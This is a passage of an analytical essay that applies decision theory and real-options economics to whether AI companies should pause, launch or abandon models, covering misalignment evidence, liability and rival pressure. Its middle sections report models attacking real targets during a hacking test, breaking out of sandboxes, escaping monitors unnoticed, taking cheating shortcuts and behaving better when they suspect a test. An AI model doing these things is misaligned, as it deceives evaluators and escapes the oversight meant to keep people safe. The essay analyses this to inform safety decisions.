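or 28 > 20 + 18(1 − q), which requires q to be above 56 percent. With Grace's optimism, at say 95 percent, waiting is worth 17.1 and the company should pause. With q at 30 percent, closer to wolajacy's view, waiting is worth 5.4 and the company should release now for 10.

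The stakes matter as much as q does. If a safe model earned 200 in the second year, the company should pause only if it were at least 96 percent sure it could restart. wolajacy's essay resembles this case, since it holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a harmful model would lose 400 rather than 280, the expected harm would be 40, more than the 38 the company could expect to earn over both years. It should then stop even if it could never restart. Grace holds a version of this view, that the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. Anyone who accepts that can decide to stop without settling the dispute about restarting.

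Some advocates of a halt do expect it to last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a worldwide halt until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. They want governments to build an "off switch" first, the technical and legal means to halt AI development on demand. In real-options terms, governments would pay now for a right to stop that they don't yet have.

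Without such preparation, a company or government that plans to pause at the last safe moment may miss it. The essay *AI pause* argues that stopping takes time, during which the danger keeps growing, and that one pause would make later pauses easier. Bostrom fears that people will instead think an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more.

How long a pause lasts also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom considers a permanent halt least likely when a leading company pauses on its own and uses up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. The risk of a permanent halt is greater with a government moratorium, and greater still with a tightly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. But a company that pauses alone might lose its investors to its rivals. The industry would then keep its funding and AI development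 would restart easily, while the company that paused might struggle to restart.

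## How strong must evidence of misalignment be to justify a pause?

Fairly weak evidence can justify a pause if the company uses the time to run a good test. Abandoning the model requires much stronger evidence, because the company gives up everything it could have earned from a model that may well be safe.

### One model and three choices

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has finished a model and does not know whether it is misaligned. Launching a safe model is worth 100, launching a misaligned one causes a catastrophe that costs 1,000, and abandoning the model yields 0. The company can also pause, at a cost of 15, to run a test that 80 percent of misaligned models fail and 90 percent of safe models pass. It then launches the model if it passes and abandons it if it fails.

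With p as the probability of misalignment, the expected values are

Launch = 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Pause = −15 + 0.9 × 100(1 − p) − 0.2 × 1,000p = 75 − 290p

| Probability of misalignment | Launch | Pause | Abandon | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 72.1 | 0 | Launch |
| 5% | 45 | 60.5 | 0 | Pause |
| 20% | −120 | 17 | 0 | Pause |
| 40% | −340 | −41 | 0 | Abandon |

The company should launch if p is below about 3.1 percent, pause if p is between about 3.1 and 26 percent, and abandon the model if p is higher. A larger loss, a close rival or a costlier pause would move these cutoffs.

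Without the option to pause, the company would launch below a cutoff of about 9.1 percent and abandon the model above it. The option to pause therefore prevents some launches and some abandonments. At 20 percent, a company without a test would abandon the model, but with the test, the model has about a three-in-four chance of passing, after which the company can launch it.

A pause lowers a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to 1 percent rather than to zero, because the test misses a fifth of misaligned models.

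### Turning evidence into a probability

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if the model is misaligned than if it is not. Suppose 16 percent of misaligned models would lie about their work in a certain test, and so would 10 percent of safe ones. A lie in that test then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, uses it like this:

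odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 2 percent corresponds to odds of 0.0204. The pause cutoff of 3.1 percent corresponds to odds of 0.0318, which is 1.6 times as high, so a company that starts at 2 percent should pause after that one lie. To abandon the model, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17, such as behaviour that 85 percent of misaligned models and only 5 percent of safe ones would show.

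| Starting probability | Ratio that justifies a pause | Ratio that justifies abandonment | Ratio for abandonment if the company can't pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.3 | 69 | 20 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 35 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 5% | Already justified | 6.6 | 1.9 |

The decision to pause depends heavily on the prior, which is the probability of misalignment assumed before the incident. Two executives can agree on how strongly an incident points to misalignment and still disagree about pausing, because one started at 0.5 percent and the other at 2 percent.

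Several weak warnings can together justify a pause. Two independent incidents with likelihood ratios of 1.3 each have a combined ratio of 1.69, which is enough if the prior probability of misalignment is 2 percent. The company can multiply the ratios only if the incidents are independent, because ten lies with a single cause, such as one badly worded prompt, are only slightly stronger evidence than one lie.

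### What the test is worth

Suppose the test cleared 90 percent of models whether or not they were misaligned. At p = 5 percent, a company that paused and followed the result would get 0.9 × 45 − 15 = 25.5, compared with 45 for launching at once, because the delay would cost 15 and the test would block a tenth of launches at random. Pausing but launching whatever the result would be slightly better, at 30, but still worse than not pausing.

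The value of information is decision theorists' term for the gain from deciding after a test rather than now. At 5 percent, the original test is worth 30.5 before its cost and a perfect test would be worth 50, so the company should not pay more than 50 for a test.

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. At p = 1 percent, a failed test raises the probability only to 7.5 percent. That is below the 9.1 percent threshold, so the company would launch anyway and has no reason to run the test, even if it is free.

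The range in which a pause makes sense shrinks quickly as the test gets worse. In this table, the test still clears 90 percent of safe models.

| Misaligned models caught | Pause if p is between |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% and 25.9% |
| 50% | 4.9% and 12.7% |
| 30% | 8.1% and 9.5% |
| Less than 26.5% | Never |

A company with a poor test for misalignment should abandon the model if it is worried enough to stop, and launch it otherwise. Pausing makes sense only if the company uses the time to make the model safer.

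### When to stop testing

A company that can repeat a test needs a rule for when it has enough evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The inspector updates the likelihood ratio after every result rather than fixing the number of tests in advance. The inspector rejects the batch if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests again. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average.

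Wald set the limits according to the error rates the inspector would accept, but in the example they depend on the costs. If the company can repeat the test as often as it likes at a cost of 15 each time, and the results are independent, it should keep testing while p is between about 2.6 and 56 percent. Suppose p starts at 20 percent. One pass lowers it to 5.3 percent, so the company tests again. A second pass lowers it to 1.2 percent, and the company launches the model. If the model had failed the first test, p would have risen to 67 percent and the company would have abandoned it.

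The upper limit is much higher than the 26 percent for a single test, because a company that can require several passes in a row can justify testing a model it has considerable reason to suspect. This depends heavily on the tests being independent. If a misaligned model passed once because it recognised the test, it will probably do so again, and a second pass adds almost no evidence.

### When the model suspects a test

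Real warnings are harder to interpret than the example suggests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a working internet connection. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run it tried to attack people outside the exercise through the software they rely on.

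The likelihood ratio of this incident depends on how often a safe model would do the same thing. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If that belief were sincere and reasonable, safe models might attack too. In the example, if 40 percent of safe models failed instead of 10 percent, the likelihood ratio of a failure would fall from 8 to 2.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

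Anthropic revised its estimate after incidents of this kind. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The change is in the right direction, but the rating is not a numerical probability, so it cannot be compared with a cutoff of 3.1 percent.

The November results for the next model, Mythos 5.2, looked much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk as low. It also said the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour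 in real use harder to predict.

In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It changes the likelihood ratio only if the model behaves differently because of it.

There is some evidence that awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model did in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large this influence is, or whether it makes the model behave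 better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had made the most difference in earlier experiments.

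Suppose that a model that suspects it is being tested passes some share of the tests it would otherwise fail, and this share is the same for safe and misaligned models. The table starts from p = 5 percent, where launching immediately is worth 45.

| Failures that suspicion prevents | Likelihood ratio of a pass | p after a pass | p after a failure | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.2% | 29.6% | 60.5 |
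| 50% | 0.63 | 3.2% | 29.6% | 45.3 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 4.3% | 29.6% | 36.1 |
| 96% | 0.97 | 4.9% | 29.6% | 31.2 |

A failure is as strong a sign of misalignment as before, but a pass becomes weaker and weaker evidence against it. peralice's result is close to the 80 percent row, where a pass barely lowers the probability of misalignment and the pause isn't worth its cost. The 96 percent row is a worst case, in which the model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test.

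Models can also behave worse when a prompt looks like a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review from June 2026, describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which rewriting prompts to look like ordinary use reduced deception in older models by about 25 percent. A company therefore has to measure the effect for each model, because it can't assume that tests make a model look safer than it is.

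The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is strong evidence of safety if it came from improved training, but hardly evidence at all if the newer models behaved better because they detected that they were being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct.

### Making a pass informative again

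One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. According to the June review, adding typos and a plausible backstory to a prompt made models much less likely to notice a test, and models could barely distinguish actual use from OpenAI's tests based on real user traffic. But if a company trains on those tests, the model can learn to recognise them. Anthropic found that one set of tests using artificial temptations resembled scenarios it had used in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. During the last phase of training, the share of those tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent.

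A model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but only if it writes the suspicion down. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity, but a signal there may accompany the model's behaviour without causing it.

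A company can also monitor what the model does during use, which could catch some of what the tests missed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, gives figures for an experiment in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards for the experiment. It still considers monitoring useful.

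If a company's tests are no longer informative, it should spend a pause building better ones. Apollo had this problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised tests so often that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has a large sample of misaligned frontier models, so nobody can measure how often a test catches one. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and check whether their tests detect it, but a model that became misaligned by accident may act differently. The prior probability that a model is misaligned is even less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who tentatively agrees with the low rating for Mythos 5.2, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

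However, the company only needs to know which of three ranges the probability is in, and the range for pausing is wide. It should pause whether it thinks the probability is 5 percent or 20 percent. Mistakes near a cutoff also lose little expected value. Launching at 4 percent instead of pausing, for example, loses 7. Large mistakes are worse when the company wrongly launches than when it wrongly pauses, since pausing at 1 percent loses 17, while launching at 20 percent loses 137.

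A company that accepts these payoffs and launches is acting as though p were below 3.1 percent, whatever probability it states, if any. Verbal ratings make this harder to check. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected "very unlikely". A reader could take that to mean 5 percent or 0.1 percent, and in the example the company should launch at 0.1 percent but not at 5 percent.

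The objection is more serious if people disagree about whether a test result is evidence for or against misalignment. One researcher may take a clean test record as a sign of safety, while another may think a record this clean suggests the model is hiding something. Another pass has a likelihood ratio for misalignment below 1 for the first researcher and above 1 for the second, so more passes move them further apart. A pause can't settle that dispute unless they agree beforehand what each result would mean, and they may not be able to.

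### Planning for the worst probability

In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where they are not. In many models of Knightian uncertainty, the decision-maker considers a range of probabilities and picks the choice whose worst expected value across that range is highest. Economists call such a decision-maker ambiguity-averse.

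*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, 2007) applies this to real options. In its model, a firm decides when to make an irreversible investment and is unsure of the probabilities that govern its future profits. Greater ordinary risk makes the opportunity more valuable, as in the earlier models, but greater Knightian uncertainty makes it less valuable because the firm plans for the worst probabilities. Greater Knightian uncertainty also makes the firm wait for higher profits before investing, because investing commits it to income it can't assess.

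Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang showed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011) that ambiguity aversion can also make people act sooner, when the payoff from waiting is more uncertain than the payoff from acting. An ambiguity-averse firm that can close a plant for a known sum, but doesn't know the odds of a recovery, closes it sooner than a firm that is sure of the odds. In the earlier closure example, a company that thinks revenue might shrink by 5 percent a year, and plans for that, would close when revenue falls to 7.7 instead of 6.1. Miao and Wang found that with extreme ambiguity aversion, it can be best to ignore the value of waiting and follow the ordinary NPV rule.

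For the AI company, doubts about different things lead to different choices:

| What the company is unsure about | Choice using the midpoint | Choice using the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| p is between 1% and 4% | Launch (72.5, against 67.8 for a pause) | Pause (63.4, against 56 for launching) |
| p is between 5% and 30% | Pause (24.3) | Abandon (0, against −12 for a pause) |
| p is 4%, but the test may catch anywhere from 20% to 80% of misaligned models | Launch (56, against 51.4 for a pause) | Launch (56, against 39.4 for a pause) |

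In the last row, a company that was sure of the 80 percent figure would pause, for a value of 63.4, but one that doubts the test launches instead. Being very uncertain is therefore not in itself an argument for pausing. It is a reason to pause if the company is unsure about its model, but if the doubt is about its tests, the company has a reason to choose now between launching and abandoning.

The decision under the worst-case rule also depends on the highest value of p in the range. If the company includes 30 percent, it abandons the model, even if almost nobody there believes p is that high. Choosing the range therefore takes as much judgement as choosing a single probability.

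### Choices that hold up under many assumptions

In robust decision-making, analysts calculate how each choice would perform under many combinations of assumptions, instead of starting from one forecast. They then look for a choice that does tolerably well under most combinations, and for the conditions that would make it fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

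Suppose p in the example could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. If the test is good, pausing is the robust choice, because it is never more than 17 worse than the best choice, while abandoning can be 89 worse and launching 137 worse. If the test might catch only 20 percent of misaligned models, pausing is no longer robust, because a company that trusts the test could do 103 worse than by abandoning the model. The company should therefore check the quality of its test before arguing about whether p is 5 or 10 percent.

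Some researchers doubt that companies should base launch decisions on such calculations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI systems and notes that most AI risk standards predate them. The estimate also usually comes from the company that wants to launch, which has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Lowering p from 4 to 3 percent is enough to turn a pause into a launch.

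Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that to set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It would base its decisions mainly on those levels, because it can measure capabilities more reliably than the probability of a catastrophe. Relying on capabilities makes it harder to adjust the numbers under pressure to launch. A capability test shows how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, but a company still needs other evidence to judge whether it is.

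## Does it matter who bears the loss?

A company that counts only its shareholders' losses will launch models that are much too dangerous for everyone else. Limited liability means shareholders can lose what their shares are worth but do not have to pay the company's debts. If a model does ten times as much damage as the company is worth, other people bear at least nine tenths of it.

In the launch example, a catastrophe costs 1,000. Suppose the company is worth 100, so its shareholders lose only 100. Their expected values are

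Launch = 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

Pause = −15 + 0.9 × 100(1 − p) − 0.2 × 100p = 75 − 110p

For shareholders, launching is best until p reaches about 28 percent, rather than 3.1 percent. At 5 percent, they get 90 from launching and 69.5 from pausing. At 20 percent, launching is still their best choice and is worth 60 to them, but it is worth −120 when everyone's losses are included. Better evidence about the model would not settle this disagreement, because shareholders and the public can agree on p and still prefer different choices.

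The comparison is a little unfair to the company, because customers also gain from a safe model. If the total benefit of a launch and the total cost of a delay were three times the company's own, society's cutoff would rise from 3.1 to 9 percent. Both would have to be ten times the company's own to justify the shareholders' cutoff.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Society would want a company to minimise

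safety spending + chance of an accident × harm

but a company that cares only about expected profit minimises

safety spending + chance of an accident × the company's assets

A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for spends too little on safety. It also takes on projects it should have declined. For example, an electric utility with only $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

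The liability rule can affect both how much safety work a company does and whether it launches. Suppose a launch has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and safety work costing 4 would halve that chance. The work saves society 25 on average. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, but one with assets of 100 can pay no more than that. The work therefore saves it only 2.5 on average, and it skips the work. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Skipping the work would cost it 5 on average, so it does the work. But it then doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to launch. If the work cost 10, the company would skip it under either rule.

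Shavell also considers requiring companies to insure themselves in full. The premium would equal the expected harm (50 in this example without the safety work), so the company would decide as if it bore the whole loss. This works only if insurers can observe how careful the company is. If they can't, a utility with $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy might neglect inspections and staff training, because the insurer would pay for any accident.

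Insurance may not be available for the worst AI accidents. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise. Insurers can't reward a company for making its model safer unless they can assess the model's safety.

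A rich company is not judgment-proof for smaller harms, because it can pay the damages. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so at that value, damages for an accident that killed about 13,000 people would use up the money. Liability can therefore deter the company from causing ordinary accidents, but it deters less as the possible harm grows beyond what the company could pay.

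### Risk-shifting

Shareholders of a company with debts can also gain at their lenders' expense. Suppose a company owes 100, due next year, and can choose between two projects. One will certainly pay 110. The other has an even chance of paying 180 or nothing, an average of 90. Shareholders keep 10 with the first project. With the second, they keep 80 half the time, an average of 40, so they prefer it even though it is worth less overall and reduces the lenders' expected repayment from 100 to 50.

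Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, used option pricing to explain why shareholders in a company with debt may favor risk. Shareholders in effect hold a call option on the company, with the debt as the strike price, so they gain from a wider spread of outcomes. Economists call the resulting temptation to take more risk "risk-shifting".

Suppose the company is worth 100 and owes 60 in debt. Its shareholders then lose only 40 in a catastrophe but still receive all the profit from a safe launch.

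| Whose loss counts | Size of the loss | Launch if p is below | Abandon if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of a company with debts of 60 | 40 | 59.5% | 76.5% |
| Shareholders of a company without debt | 100 | 27.8% | 68.2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.1% | 25.9% |

Debt also makes safety work less attractive to shareholders. Work that costs 4 and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points saves them an expected 5 if they would lose 100 in the catastrophe, but only 2 if they would lose 40 because lenders bear the rest.

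Lenders can anticipate all this. Jensen and Meckling note that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000. Lenders charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to gamble with borrowed money. No contract can cover every risky decision, but lenders can at least negotiate. People whom a misaligned model might harm usually have no contract with the company and can't charge it for the risk.

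How much each problem matters depends on how an AI company raises its money:

- **Equity.** A company financed only by shares has no lenders to exploit. The judgment-proof problem still applies to any harm greater than the company can pay for.
- **Debt.** Borrowing adds risk-shifting, which is worst when the company is close to insolvency and its owners have little left to lose. The problem is smaller if lenders can convert their loans into shares, because they then share in the gains from a gamble.
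- **Prepayments.** Customers who pay in advance are lending to the company until it delivers. They rarely get the protections a bank would demand, but they can refuse to renew. Some of Anthropic's contracts also include uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If Anthropic were bankrupt, it couldn't honour them in full.

Anthropic has large fixed obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover its chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. But Mowshowitz calculates that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. With that and its cash reserves, its owners have little reason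 to gamble at their lenders' expense. A sharp fall in revenue could change this, because the rent would still be due. For now, the judgment-proof problem is more serious than the incentive to gamble with lenders' money.

### What might restrain the company

Executives and shareholders would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to pause. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone and p is 5 percent. Pausing lowers each person's chance of dying by 4 percentage points, which is worth $400,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. Compared with pausing, launching gains shareholders 20.5 percent of the company's value, so an employee with more than about $2 million in shares would still gain more than they lose by launching. Founders have a stronger reason to pause, because very rich people probably value their lives at much more than $10 million.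 The reason is weaker for disasters that would mostly hurt other people, and for anyone who believes that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

Investors who own shares in many companies would lose on all of them in a global disaster, so they should want an AI company to be more cautious than it would be if it considered only its own value. At Anthropic, however, these investors can't outvote the founders, who control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

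A company's reputation gives it a reason to avoid small and medium-sized incidents, including those for which nobody could win a lawsuit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. But reputation is part of a company's value, so its loss in a catastrophe is already included in the 100, and concern for it does not bring the other 900 into the decision.

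A public-benefit charter allows directors to count those losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board.

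The directors must balance these interests, but the law does not set how much weight each one gets, and the decision depends on that weight. If they count other people's losses at a tenth of their full value, the cutoff for launching falls from 27.8 to 15.4 percent, and if they count them at half, it falls to 5.6 percent. Outsiders also have little legal power to insist on a particular weight, because only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

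Mowshowitz doubts that the structure will make the company much more cautious. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so its focus on them is weak evidence of how the directors would act.

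### What a social planner would accept

Economists compare private choices with those of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones calculated how large a risk of extinction such a planner would accept for faster growth.

In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so the planner should use the AI while

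6 × δ < 10 percent

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner stops immediately. At 1 percent, the planner continues until people are so rich that another year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a risk-aversion coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the planner continues for 40 years and accepts a total risk of one in three. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

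Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, growth is 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

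With a coefficient of 2, unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement. Longer lives raise the cutoff much more, because they directly offset the years people might lose.

These cutoffs are for a choice between adopting AI and never using it, so they should be compared with the launch example without the option to pause. In that example, shareholders would launch at any p below 50 percent, but the cutoff drops to 9.1 percent when everyone's losses are included. Jones's planner is more cautious than those shareholders in every case except when risk aversion is about 1 and AI brings either longer lives or unlimited consumption. This planner counts all of society's gains, so the shareholders can't justify their higher cutoff by citing benefits to customers.

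The results depend on how much weight the planner gives the future. With risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, discounting future years much less lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives don't get longer, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they do. Jones also leaves out waiting and safety research, either of which could lower the acceptable risk of adopting AI today. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to the model and, after a correction in 2025, finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

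### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). This estimate counts only people alive today.

In the main case of the March 2025 draft, Jones assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent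 in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce.

The 15.8 percent figure looks too high on the draft's assumptions. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The model seems to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life.

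A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Whether it could do so is a question about safety research that falls outside the model. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a high willingness to pay. Even with a risk near the bottom of expert estimates, their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it, but they assume the money is certain to eliminate the risk.

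Even if safety work is worthwhile for society, a company may have little financial reason to pay for it. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. For shareholders of a $1 trillion company, the same reduction protects $1 billion of expected value. Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

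## Should a company continue because a rival will?

A rival gives a company a good reason to continue only if the rival is likely to launch while the company pauses and the rival's system would be about as dangerous as the company's own. Then pausing costs the company its profit and makes nobody much safer. The argument weakens quickly if the rival might hold back or its system would be safer.

The earlier models assumed that an opportunity would still exist after a wait. In Pindyck's widget example, building the factory now is worth $300 and the option to wait a year is worth $386. If there is a chance q that a rival builds first and takes all the customers, waiting is worth $386(1 − q), so the company should wait only if q is below 22 percent. Economists call such models option games because they combine real options with game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do.

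### Racing or waiting together

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) presents the classic model of two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. As Steg explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2016), the technology gets cheaper over time, so both firms would like to wait. But the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit for a while, because the second would have to share the market and can't yet justify the cost. Each firm therefore tries to adopt just before the other, which economists call preemption. The adoption date gets earlier until being first is worth no more than being second.

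Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can instead wait and adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) found the same two outcomes in research. In its model, two firms can each pay to start work on the same patent, whose value changes unpredictably, and only the first to make the discovery gets anything. Let L(x) be the value of starting alone when the patent is worth x, and C(x) the value to each firm if both wait until the best moment for a joint start.

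- If L(x) > C(x) at any point before the joint start, one firm starts early and the other follows later.
- If L(x) ≤ C(x) all the way, both firms can wait, and they wait longer than a firm without a rival would.

The firms race if L is higher at even one point, because each would want to start just before the other did. Otherwise, both hold back because starting would provoke the rival, which would have less reason to wait once it could lose the patent any day. In the working-paper version, Weeds (2000) compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints. Joint waiting is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile or discoveries take longer. If discovery follows almost immediately, the first firm starts as soon as it expects to break even, and the option to wait is worth nothing.

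Even when two firms could both wait, and would do better by waiting, fear alone can start a race. If each expects the other to start early, its best reply is to start early too. These expectations depend partly on how the firms react to each other. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) studies firms that add capacity in steps. If extra investment by one firm leads the other to invest more too, neither gains by rushing, and waiting keeps some of its value. With simpler strategies, the firms end up in a "preemption trap" where investments have an NPV of zero.

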